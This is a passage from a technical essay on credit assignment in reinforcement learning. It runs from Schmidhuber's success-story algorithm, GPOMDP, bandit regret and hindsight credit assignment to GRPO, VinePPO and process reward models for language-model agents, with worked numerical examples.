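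The method is similar to that of the engineer who tests fifty walking gaits on the same track. It learns nothing about one program from testing another, even if the two differ by only one instruction. Demski calls it "incredibly dumb" next to AIXI, and Glasmachers and Schmidhuber don't claim it is practical. But it learns to act without learning to predict, so the strict claim that this is impossible is false wherever episodes are available.

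### Learning in a single life

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already developed a method that doesn't need episodes. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an agent whose policy can change itself. The agent records its changes so that it can undo them. From time to time it checks whether its average reward since the latest surviving change is higher than its average since the one before. If it isn't, the agent undoes the latest change and repeats the test on the previous one.

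Suppose an agent earns 100 units of reward in its first 100 steps and then makes change A. By step 200 its total is 230. It has earned 1.3 per step since A, compared with 1.15 over its whole life, so it keeps A and makes change B. By step 300 its total is 350. It has earned 1.2 per step since B but 1.25 since A, so it undoes B. The average since A is still higher than the lifetime average of 1.17, so the agent keeps A.

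The policy also controls when these checks happen. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) says that the agent therefore learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The method assumes that changes followed by higher reward will remain useful, but not that the agent can see the full state of its environment. Schmidhuber and colleagues don't guarantee that it will find the best policy or how fast it will work.

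Demski considers this real progress but gives an example where it fails. Subtracting the current time from every reward in any environment, so that the reward at step 50 is 50 lower, doesn't change how much the choice of actions matters. But it makes later periods look worse than earlier ones. If an agent's first change raises the reward by 10 per step, the average reward since the change exceeds the lifetime average only until step 20. Any check after that undoes the change, even though it was an improvement. An agent that predicted the downward trend could subtract it and keep the change, much as managers can disregard losses due to a recession. Prediction prevents a serious error here, although learning doesn't require it.

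### Evolution and Shapley values

Demski mentioned evolution as a counterexample. It improves policies directly, without a critic, because reproductive success shows which genomes did better. Shah asked why a reinforcement learner with a good reward function couldn't do the same. Demski replied that evolution compares many genomes in each generation, while an agent takes one action at a time. An agent that could try several actions at each step and see each result would have the counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened had it acted differently. An animal also can't use evolution's signal during its own lifetime, because the signal requires animals to die.

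Another reader suggested a method related to Shapley values, which divide a group's earnings according to what each member contributes. Suppose A and B earn 100 together, but A alone would earn 60 and B alone would earn 20. If A joins first, A adds 60 and B adds 40. If B joins first, B adds 20 and A adds 80. Averaging over the two orders gives A a Shapley value of 70 and B 30. The reader's version would credit each part of a system with how much worse the result would be without it, which gives A 80 and B 40. These credits add up to 120 instead of 100 because both include the 20 gained from cooperation.

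Both calculations require payoffs that nobody has observed. A and B see only the 100 they earned together, not what either would have earned alone. A full Shapley calculation for ten components needs the payoffs of all 1,024 possible subsets. An engineer can rerun a program with parts removed, but an agent in a single stream of experience needs a model to estimate what would have happened. Such an agent can therefore use Shapley values to divide credit only once it has a model.

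Removing a part also doesn't show what a small adjustment to it would do. A person who lost all their blood would die, but that doesn't mean more blood would help them. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which is what a learner usually needs.

### REINFORCE without episodes

Shah's main objection was that REINFORCE learns to act without a critic, and that critics only make learning more efficient. Demski replied that REINFORCE relies on episodes, so an agent whose episode never ended would never update. Shah then suggested a version that updates after every reward and gives less credit to actions further in the past, but doubted that anyone could prove anything interesting about it.

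Demski first saw the declining credit as a crude, fixed model in which recent actions matter more, but then changed position. Suppose a punishment arrives every hour whatever the agent does. The rule makes the actions just before it less likely, but it also makes their alternatives less likely when the agent tries those instead, so the errors cancel in the long run. The declining credit can also be interpreted as a discount rate, which describes how much the agent cares about later rewards and involves no assumptions about causes. Demski concluded that REINFORCE "now seems like a plausible counterexample", although it might depend on properties such as ergodicity.

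Shah's version already existed, along with a convergence result. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a conference paper from 2000 that appeared online 25 years later, describe an algorithm called GPOMDP. At each step the agent multiplies a running trace by β, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the gradient of the log probability of its latest action:

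z ← βz + ∇ln π(a)

It then multiplies the trace by the reward that follows and averages the results over time. An action taken k steps before a reward therefore gets credit in proportion to βᵏ. The agent needs one unbroken stream of experience, but it doesn't need value estimates or knowledge of the underlying state.

Baxter and Bartlett state that this average converges with probability 1 to an approximation of the true gradient of the long-run average reward. They assume that under each policy the environment settles into a single long-run pattern, whatever state it started in. The mixing time, τ, measures how long this takes. The error of the approximation is at most proportional to τ(1 − β), so when the mixing time is long, β must be close to 1 to keep this bound small. But the experience needed for a given precision grows in proportion to τ/(1 − β)². If the mixing time is ten times as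 long, the agent may therefore need a thousand times as much experience to guarantee the same accuracy.

Demski has since added a section on policy gradients to the essay, accepting that the errors in individual updates average out. Demski still objects that the agent has to return to similar situations repeatedly, which in the real world could take longer than the life of the universe. GPOMDP's assumption supports this objection. For instance, if an agent can destroy its only source of reward, a policy that sometimes does so will eventually end with no reward, and the agent can't learn how to postpone the loss from the gradient of the long-run average.

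Learning to predict can also make an agent worse at acting. Baxter and Bartlett describe a problem with three states in which a learner starts with the best policy and fits a simple value function to what it observes. Choosing actions by the fitted values then gives a worse policy. The value function can't represent the true values, and fitting reduces its average error without preserving the order of the states, which determines the learner's choices. GPOMDP, combined with a method for choosing the size of each step, learned a nearly optimal policy for the same problem.

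Demski later commented that the essay would need a significant rewrite. The introduction had moved quickly to the gradient gap, and a better version would have discussed credit assignment algorithms in more detail. In the revised essay, Demski still asks for a model-free method that is as intelligent as AIXI. This leaves the weaker claim that learning without predictions is possible but noisy, and depends on the environment repeating itself.

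### What missing counterfactuals cost

Bandit theory gives a more exact answer to the claim that an agent can't learn without knowing what the alternatives would have yielded. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) consider a gambler who chooses among K slot machines and sees only the payoff of the machine chosen. An adversary may fix the payoffs in advance to any values between 0 and 1, so past payoffs need not predict future ones.

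Their algorithm, Exp3, chooses machines at random with known probabilities. After each round it estimates the payoff of every machine:

- For the machine it chose, the estimate is the payoff divided by the probability of choosing that machine.
- For every other machine, the estimate is zero.

Suppose a machine would pay 0.6 and the algorithm chooses it with probability 0.2. The estimate is 0.6/0.2 = 3 when the machine is chosen and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.6, the true payoff. Exp3 passes these estimates to a version of Hedge, which needs a score for every option. Exp3 also chooses uniformly at random with a small probability, so that it never stops testing a machine that started badly. REINFORCE makes the same correction by using ∇ln π, which equals ∇π divided by π.

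If the algorithm knows the number of rounds T in advance, its expected regret against the best single machine is at most

2.63 √(T K ln K)

With ten machines, this bound is about 1,260 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.13 per round, and falls to 0.013 per round after a million. With full feedback, Hedge's regret is of order √(T ln K). Not seeing the rewards of the other machines therefore multiplies regret by roughly √K, so the agent needs about K times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. Auer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(KT), so most of this increase is unavoidable.

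The estimates summarize past payoffs and don't predict anything. They are correct on average because the agent knows how likely it was to choose each machine, which doesn't require understanding the machines. Someone could call the running totals a second level of learning, but they don't need the protected system of beliefs that concerned Demski. The agent learns more slowly because it doesn't see the payoffs of the options it didn't choose, but the delay is modest when the set of options is fixed.

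Exp3 can also be extended to strategies, and this extension is its largest improvement on Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's search. Suppose a million strategies each recommend one of ten machines in every round. Treating each strategy as a separate machine would make the regret bound grow with the square root of the number of strategies. But one payoff is evidence about every strategy that might have recommended that machine, so Auer and colleagues obtain regret of order √(KT ln N) for N strategies. Going from ten strategies to a million multiplies this bound by only about 2.4.

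### When actions change later payoffs

Exp3 handles the missing payoffs of the machines the agent didn't choose, but not delayed consequences. Its guarantee compares the agent's total with what another machine would have paid in the same rounds. That comparison makes sense when the payoffs are fixed in advance, but not when they depend on the agent's earlier choices.

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays a game in which each player cooperates or defects, and its opponent always copies the agent's previous move. The agent earns 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. An agent that always defects soon earns 0.2 per round. Its regret is zero, because cooperating against a defecting opponent would have earned it 0 in each of those rounds. But if the agent had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the agent would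 have earned 0.6 per round.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret as a better measure. It compares the agent's total reward with what it would have received if it had followed the alternative throughout and the environment had responded to those actions. For the agent that always defects, policy regret stays at about 0.4 per round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts, and that some opponents make policy regret grow in proportion to time whatever algorithm the agent uses.

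Arora and colleagues prove that low policy regret is possible if the environment's responses depend on only a limited number of recent actions. The agent repeats each choice for a block of rounds longer than that limit and treats the block as a single trial. In the game above, 100 rounds of cooperation yield at least 59.4, even if the opponent begins by defecting, while 100 rounds of defection yield at most 20.8. An agent that applies Exp3 to whole blocks therefore learns to cooperate. The drawback is that 10,000 rounds now provide only 100 trials.

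The blocks act as episodes, and the limit on memory means that what happens in one block has little effect on the next. GPOMDP's mixing time and the finite episodes of Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's search play a similar role. *Partial Agency* describes learning as "basically episodic", with ergodicity and discounting acting as soft boundaries between episodes. The bandit results support that part of Demski's view, though they undermine the claim that an agent needs predictions to learn.

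Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than time if rewards can depend on actions arbitrarily far in the past. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two doors, and its first choice determines whether it earns 1 or 0 in every later round. If it knows nothing about the doors, it can only guess, so it loses half the possible reward on average. Learning a predictor doesn't help, because the agent has no experience of the doors before it chooses. A Bayesian agent can do better than guessing only if its prior favours the right door or it has seen relevant evidence elsewhere.

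## Inferring from an outcome which action mattered

Exp3 credits only the machine it chose, but one outcome can also be evidence about actions the agent didn't take. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayes' rule to extract this evidence. Hindsight credit assignment (HCA) estimates how likely the agent was to have taken each action given what followed, whereas a critic predicts what will follow an action.

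### Bayes' rule applied to past actions

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. The first succeeds with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, so the overall success rate is 0.6. After a success, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 that the agent took the first action, and 0.25 that it took the second. Dividing these hindsight probabilities by the prior of 0.5 gives ratios of 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the ratios by the overall success rate recovers the success rates of the two actions, 0.9 and 0.3.

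In general, if π(a) is the probability of an action under the policy and h(a | z) is its probability given that the return was z, then

Q(a) = the average of z · h(a | z) / π(a) over all episodes

The average includes episodes in which the agent took a different action, so each episode updates the estimates for every action. A success, counted as 1, adds an estimate of 1.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, whichever action the agent took. Exp3's method would add 2 for the chosen action and 0 for the other. Both methods are right on average, but HCA's estimates are less noisy, with a variance of 0.54 instead of 0.99 for the first action and 0.06 instead of 0.51 for the second.

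These figures are for an agent that already knows the hindsight probabilities. With a single choice, learning them is no easier than learning the two success rates. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect the benefit to come in longer tasks, where an action can lead to many different states but only a few actions could have led to a given state. The agent trains a classifier to guess its own earlier action from the situation and what came later. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the agent knows which action it took. HCA still crosses Demski's gradient gap by learning to predict, but it can predict past actions instead of future rewards.

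One version of HCA conditions on the whole return, as above, and another conditions on each later state. In the second version, a reward has no effect on an action's estimated advantage if the state where the agent receives it is equally likely whichever action the agent took. This can remove the noise from irrelevant rewards, which slows learning with REINFORCE in long episodes.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with a standard policy gradient on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs:

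- In a chain of states with a shortcut to the goal at every step, the state version learned to take the shortcut faster. It could learn about the shortcut even from episodes that took the long path.
- In a task where only the first choice affected the final reward, the state version coped best with random rewards in between. The return version did no better than the standard method, because the return contained all the noise.
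- In a single choice between two actions with overlapping rewards, both versions did better than the standard method. When the agent couldn't tell which state it had reached, only the return version did.

The hindsight probabilities also depend on the policy, so the classifier needs updating as the policy changes. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities efficiently from limited data as an open question.

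### Crediting actions for rewards instead of states

In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in the state version of HCA. Suppose an agent can pick up a key, then collects apples, and finally opens a door to a treasure if it has the key. Every state after the first includes whether the agent has the key, so the classifier can always infer whether the agent picked it up. HCA then credits picking up the key for every apple. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a slightly simplified version of HCA makes exactly the same updates as REINFORCE.

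Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward, or on learned features of the object that provided it. An action's contribution to a rewarding outcome u is

w(a, u) = h(a | u) / π(a) − 1

If the agent picks up the key half the time, getting an apple is no evidence of whether it did, so the contribution is 0. Getting the treasure means the agent must have picked up the key, so the contribution is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is correct on average if the coefficients are exact and u contains all information relevant to the size of the reward. In a simplified setting, they also prove that the variance is lowest when u is the reward alone. Adding detail about the state can only increase the variance, up to that of REINFORCE.

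One test of COCOA used the key task with 100 steps between the key and the door. The comparison methods were REINFORCE with and without a value baseline, a critic that learned action values, both versions of HCA, and TrajCV, which uses hindsight to reduce noise. With exact coefficients and values, COCOA and the critic solved the task almost immediately, while HCA barely improved on REINFORCE. When neural networks had to learn these quantities, COCOA needed fewer episodes than any other method. As the distance to the door increased, the other methods got worse, but COCOA's performance changed little.

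The task was simple enough for Meulemans and colleagues to compute the true gradient and measure each method's bias and variance. COCOA had the best signal-to-noise ratio, even when its coefficients were significantly biased. Its variance was much lower than TrajCV's, while the state version of HCA had high variance because of the false credit for apples. The return version was biased even with exact hindsight probabilities, because its formula for the advantage assumes that every return could follow every action. For example, if two actions are equally likely and one always leads to a return of 1 and the other to a return of 2, the formula gives advantages of +0.5 and +1 instead of −0.5 and +0.5.

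In a second task, the agent made a series of decisions in different contexts and received the reward for each one later. COCOA again did best, and its coefficients linked each reward to decisions in the right context. When the treasure was worth the same as one kind of apple, the version that conditioned on the reward's size did noticeably worse, but the one that used learned features still did well.

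The experiments used small tasks with few possible actions. Meulemans and colleagues expect rare rewards to be a problem in more complex tasks, because the classifier learns only from rewarding outcomes under the current policy. If rewards vary continuously, each state may have its own reward, and the false credit can return.

Researchers have since applied hindsight to language-model agents. In that setting, *From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself distinguish luck from causal contribution. COCOA's coefficients have a similar limit. They compare how often actions lead to a reward, so they can't show what a different action would have led to on a particular occasion. Suppose the agent in the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 takes the first action and succeeds. The chance that the second action would also have succeeded on that occasion could be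 anywhere from 22 to 33 per cent, depending on whether the same luck would have helped both.

### Choosing actions by assuming success

Harutyunyan and colleagues use hindsight probabilities only to assign credit, but an agent could also adopt them as its new policy. In the example, the probability of the first action would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If the agent then acted on the new policy and conditioned on success again, the probability would rise to 0.9. The odds triple each time, as they would for a Bayesian who saw evidence three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. But the agent has only assumed success, and it needs new episodes in each round to estimate the hindsight probabilities.

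The same rule works for any positive rewards:

new π(a) = π(a) · Q(a) / V

This is reward-weighted regression, which fits a new policy to past actions and weights each action by the return that followed. Like Bayes' rule, it has the same form as the standard model of natural selection. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that no round makes the policy worse and that the policy converges to the best one. The proof requires an exact update for each state, which a neural network can only approximate. In the example, the success rate rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and then to 0.84.

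The speed of learning depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Rewards of 11 and 10 multiply the odds of choosing the better action by 1.1 per round, but adding 1,000 to both reduces the factor to about 1.001. Researchers often make rewards positive by exponentiating them. Štrupl and colleagues showed that transformations of this kind can change which policy is best, contrary to some earlier claims.

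### Mistaking luck for skill

Other methods condition on a particular return. Decision Transformer, for example, trains a neural network on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the history and the return that followed. An engineer then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the actions the network predicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller network did about as well on most of the simulated movement tasks, which suggests that conditioning on the return matters more than using a transformer.

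This approach fails when high returns are due to luck. Suppose one action always returns 5, while the other returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The second action is a gamble that returns 1 on average, but every episode with a return of 10 came from it. An agent that conditions on a return of 10 therefore always gambles, and more data won't help. HCA would avoid this mistake with the same records because it averages over all the returns, including the zeros from gambling.

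Asking for a return of 5 would solve this problem, but in some cases no target works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes one. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, a bad one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise give 0. If the recorded agent took the good action only 10 per cent of the time, half of all successes came from the bad one. A policy conditioned on success therefore chooses each action half the time, and its average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.9. A second round with new data would raise the good action's probability to 0.9, but an agent that learns only from fixed records can't collect new data.

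Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning on returns gives nearly the best policy if the environment is almost deterministic, the target return is chosen correctly and the records contain enough episodes that reached it. Even without randomness, the last condition can require a great deal of data. In one of their examples, the number of samples needed grows as 10 to the power of half the episode's length, so 20-step episodes would require around ten billion. Methods that estimate the value of each state avoid this exponential growth because they can combine good parts of different episodes.

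Agents still need a nearly deterministic environment when they repeat this process, collecting new episodes and conditioning on their outcomes again. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved that these agents are nearly optimal in environments close enough to deterministic, under conditions that include a unique best policy. When the environment is more random, a tiny change in it can cause a sudden change in performance.

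*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proposes a remedy called ESPER. It learns to sort recorded episodes into groups that reflect the agent's behaviour but not how random events turned out. It then conditions the policy on each group's average return, so it has to estimate an expected return, much as a critic does. On a gambling task, Connect Four and the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81, where 1.0 is the best possible average. Conditioning on actual returns scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

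### Control as inference

Control as inference is a family of methods that treat choosing actions as probabilistic inference. They add to each step an imaginary observation, usually called an optimality variable, whose probability grows exponentially with the reward. The agent then infers which actions it would probably have taken, given that every step was optimal. Murphy notes that this lets agents learn from data collected under other policies, and lists several widely used reinforcement learning algorithms based on it.

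Applied literally, the approach has the same problem with luck. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial on the framework, explains that conditioning on optimality changes both the agent's actions and its beliefs about its environment. The agent assumes that chance events will go its way, and may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. The tutorial solves this by keeping the environment's probabilities fixed and adjusting only the policy. The agent then maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are.

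The table shows what one update does to an agent that starts with equal probabilities for the sure 5 and the gamble.

| Rule | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|
| Condition on a return of 10 | 100% |
| Weight each episode by the exponential of its return | 94% |
| Weight each episode by its return | 17% |
| Weight each action by the exponential of its expected return | 2% |

The first two rules favour the gamble because they give a rare high return more weight than it has in the average. The last rule, the tutorial's corrected version, takes the average before the exponential, so a lucky result can't dominate.

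*Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) points out that the literal version resembles standard risk-seeking control but doesn't match it exactly, so it is unclear what the agent is maximising. The framework must also handle an agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, and *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) proposes a modified version for this purpose.

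### Penalised training as a Bayesian update

Developers often train language models on human preferences by rewarding preferred text and penalising departures from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and r the reward, training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where KL is the relative entropy between the new model and the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy for this objective is

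π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is a text and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. The proof rewrites the objective as β ln Z − β · KL(π, π*). Since Z doesn't depend on the new model, maximising the objective means getting as close as possible to π*.

Suppose the original model produces one reply with a probability of 80 per cent and another with 20 per cent, and their rewards are 1 and 2. The second reply's probability rises to 40 per cent with β = 1, 65 per cent with β = 0.5 and 99.98 per cent with β = 0.1. Without a penalty, the best policy would produce only the reply with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

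Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view is useful because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. For example, a developer who wants a model that never swears could condition the original model on producing no swear words. The developer could then train a new model to match that distribution, or keep the original and discard any output that contains a swear word. They also point out that a training method that minimises a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives comparable results. They conclude that the method works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

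However, the reward is not evidence that a text is true or that anything has happened. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the reward counts. The result also describes the best policy, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain some experimental patterns, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of that distance.

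### Active inference

Korbak and colleagues describe active inference as a further generalisation of control as inference. The theory represents an agent's goals as predictions. A person who strongly predicts a comfortable temperature but feels cold can reduce the prediction error by putting on a coat. If an agent could learn beliefs and actions by the same rule, it would not need a separate way of learning to act.

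One reason to share Demski's doubts about the theory is that an agent must keep a goal despite evidence that would change an ordinary belief. If a hungry animal treated its prediction of being fed like any other belief, it would learn to expect hunger and stop looking for food. The agent needs some way to determine which predictions to revise and which to act on, and this is close to the separation between beliefs and goals that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. The agent also has to learn which movements will make its predictions come true, so it still needs a good model of its environment.

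### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent that chooses actions by predicting them can also draw false conclusions from its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

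Now suppose an agent uses this model to imitate the expert without knowing where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of 0.5, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as another observation of the expert, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. But the agent's choice was random, so the true probability is still 0.5.

The solution is to treat the action as an intervention, written do(a), which cuts the link between the hidden fact and the choice. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent then observes, the two ways of updating are:

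- Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. The agent still learns from what it finds in the box.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an agent imitating this expert picks machine 3 and gets nothing. This result should divide the odds that the best machine is 3 rather than 1 by three. But if the agent treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds then double even though the machine paid nothing, so the agent is likely to pick machine 3 again.

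In two of three runs with conditioning, the agent mostly repeated a machine that wasn't the best. In one run, it chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and received only five payouts. In all three runs with intervention, the agent tried several machines and then mostly chose the best one. This corrected agent uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. It draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Three runs of each kind only illustrate the problem, but the reason it happens can be seen from the formulas.

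Language models can make the same mistake. For example, after writing that a café serves cheeseburgers, a model may treat the sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the available information already reveals the hidden facts. When it doesn't, recordings of experts alone can't correct the mistake, however many there are. The agent has to make its own choices during training, and an expert who knows the hidden facts has to show what they would have done in the same situation.

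Ortega and colleagues argue that aiming for a particular return is a similar error. An agent's choice of target is also an action, so it is not evidence about hidden facts in the environment. For example, deciding to aim for 10 is no evidence that the gamble will pay. Whether an agent should ever treat its own choice as evidence is a central question in evidential decision theory.

The correction requires knowing what causes what. If someone waited for the agent to choose a box and then always put the prize in that box, the agent would be right to expect the prize, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer.

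## Language-model agents and one reward for a long task

Developers often train language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a software bug with tests that a repair must pass. The model writes an attempt, which receives a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. This is the chess program's problem with many more moves. Each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), the state is the text so far, and the reward comes only with the last token.

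### GRPO: the same credit for every token

For a language model, a critic is a second large network, which roughly doubles the memory that training requires. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, give the advantage of attempt i as

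Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training makes all the tokens in the first and fourth attempts more likely and all the tokens in the second and third less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58. If all four had failed, every reward would have equaled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

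*From Reasoning to Agentic*, which covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, gives typical lengths for attempts that receive a single reward. A turn is one response from the model and the environment's reply, such as a command and its output.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated shopping and housework (WebShop, ALFWorld) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
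| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Desktop computer use (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Suppose an agent repairing software finds the faulty file at turn 3 and breaks something else at turn 40. The attempt fails, so GRPO makes both actions less likely. As with REINFORCE, such errors in assigning credit cancel over many attempts, but this can take a long time. If finding the file raises the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent, 70 per cent of the attempts that find it still end in a penalty. If half of all attempts find the file, the agent needs about 300 attempts before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error.

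In one study covered by the survey, agents trained on a single final reward fell into an "echo trap", in which they repeated safe actions such as calling the same tool with the same inputs. The survey treats this as a failure seen in one set of experiments, not as a general law about long tasks.

### Sampling continuations from the middle of an attempt

Kazemnejad and colleagues asked why GRPO does so well without a critic, and found that the critics in PPO were poor. PPO is a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. To measure the true value of a step in a solution, they had the model finish the solution 256 times from that point and counted the successes. On competition problems, the critic of a model with 7 billion parameters came within 0.05 of this value at most about 65 per cent of the time. At picking the best of five possible next steps,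 it did little better than chance for most of training. A standard measure of the critic's overall fit had looked good, but a critic can do well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. A language model can return to any point in a solution by rereading the text up to that point. At the start of each step, VinePPO has the model write nine continuations and uses the fraction that reach the right answer as the estimated value. The step's advantage is the change in value over that step. For example, a step that raises the success rate from three in nine to eight in nine has an advantage of 5/9, or 0.56, even if a later mistake makes the original attempt fail. The step where the success rate falls gets a negative advantage. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance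 of success.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO and three other methods, using models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in every case. Each of its training rounds took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and up to twice as long with the larger one. On the same hardware, it still reached PPO's best accuracy on the competition problems in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger one. Using nine continuations worked better than using one or three and took less time overall.

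The comparison with GRPO is less conclusive. Every method trained on 64 attempts per question, but that count excludes VinePPO's continuations, which can far outnumber the attempts. The experiment doesn't show how well GRPO would have done if it had used as much computation as VinePPO to make more attempts.

### Scoring steps and turns

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of an attempt, so that training doesn't have to wait for the final result. Math-Shepherd, an early example, created its training labels by sampling continuations from each step and marking the step as correct if enough of them reached the right answer. Once trained, such a model can score new steps without further sampling.

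Sampling continuations is slower for agents, because each continuation has to rerun commands, web requests and other interactions. Restarting a test environment alone can take seconds to minutes. AgentPRM therefore trains its process reward model by temporal-difference learning. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, AgentPRM's developers report eight times the sample efficiency of a process reward model trained on sampled continuations.

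Other methods compare or judge whole turns. GRPO compares whole attempts at a task, and GiGPO also compares the actions that different attempts take from the same state. For example, two attempts at a household task might reach the same kitchen, where one opens the fridge and goes on to succeed and the other opens a drawer and fails. GiGPO compares opening the fridge with opening the drawer. It did better than GRPO on simulated housework and shopping. When the group is small, however, the comparison still depends on what happened later in each attempt.

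In TARL, a language model judges each turn during training. Its developers report an improvement of more than 6 per cent in the pass rate on τ-bench, a test of conversational tool use, over strong reinforcement learning baselines. They also added mathematics problems to the training tasks, so the judge may not account for the whole gain. CARL instead updates the model only on turns where the model was very uncertain what to do. It performed as well as training on every turn with 72 per cent fewer updates, though not necessarily with 72 per cent fewer attempts.

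*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies Harutyunyan and colleagues' idea to language-model agents. Training their classifier is hard when an action can be any piece of text, so the new method, HCAPO, has a language model reassess each step after the outcome is known. *GraphHCA* (2026) reports that this extra pass raises the time for assigning credit to about 10 seconds, the longest of the methods it compares, and uses Bayes' rule to avoid it:

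h(a | success) / π(a) = P(success | next state) / P(success | current state)

For example, if an action raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, however many other actions the agent could have taken. The agent then needs only one number for each state, but that number is an estimate of the state's value, so this form of hindsight depends on the same prediction a critic makes. If the environment responds at random, the next state reflects luck as well as the action.

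*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) deals with groups in which almost every attempt fails. When an attempt reaches a state that matches one where the system has already found a successful action, the system starts a second branch with that action and compares the outcomes of the two branches. SHARP (2026) divides credit among cooperating agents with approximate Shapley values. Its developers report an average gain of 14.1 per cent over other multi-agent methods.

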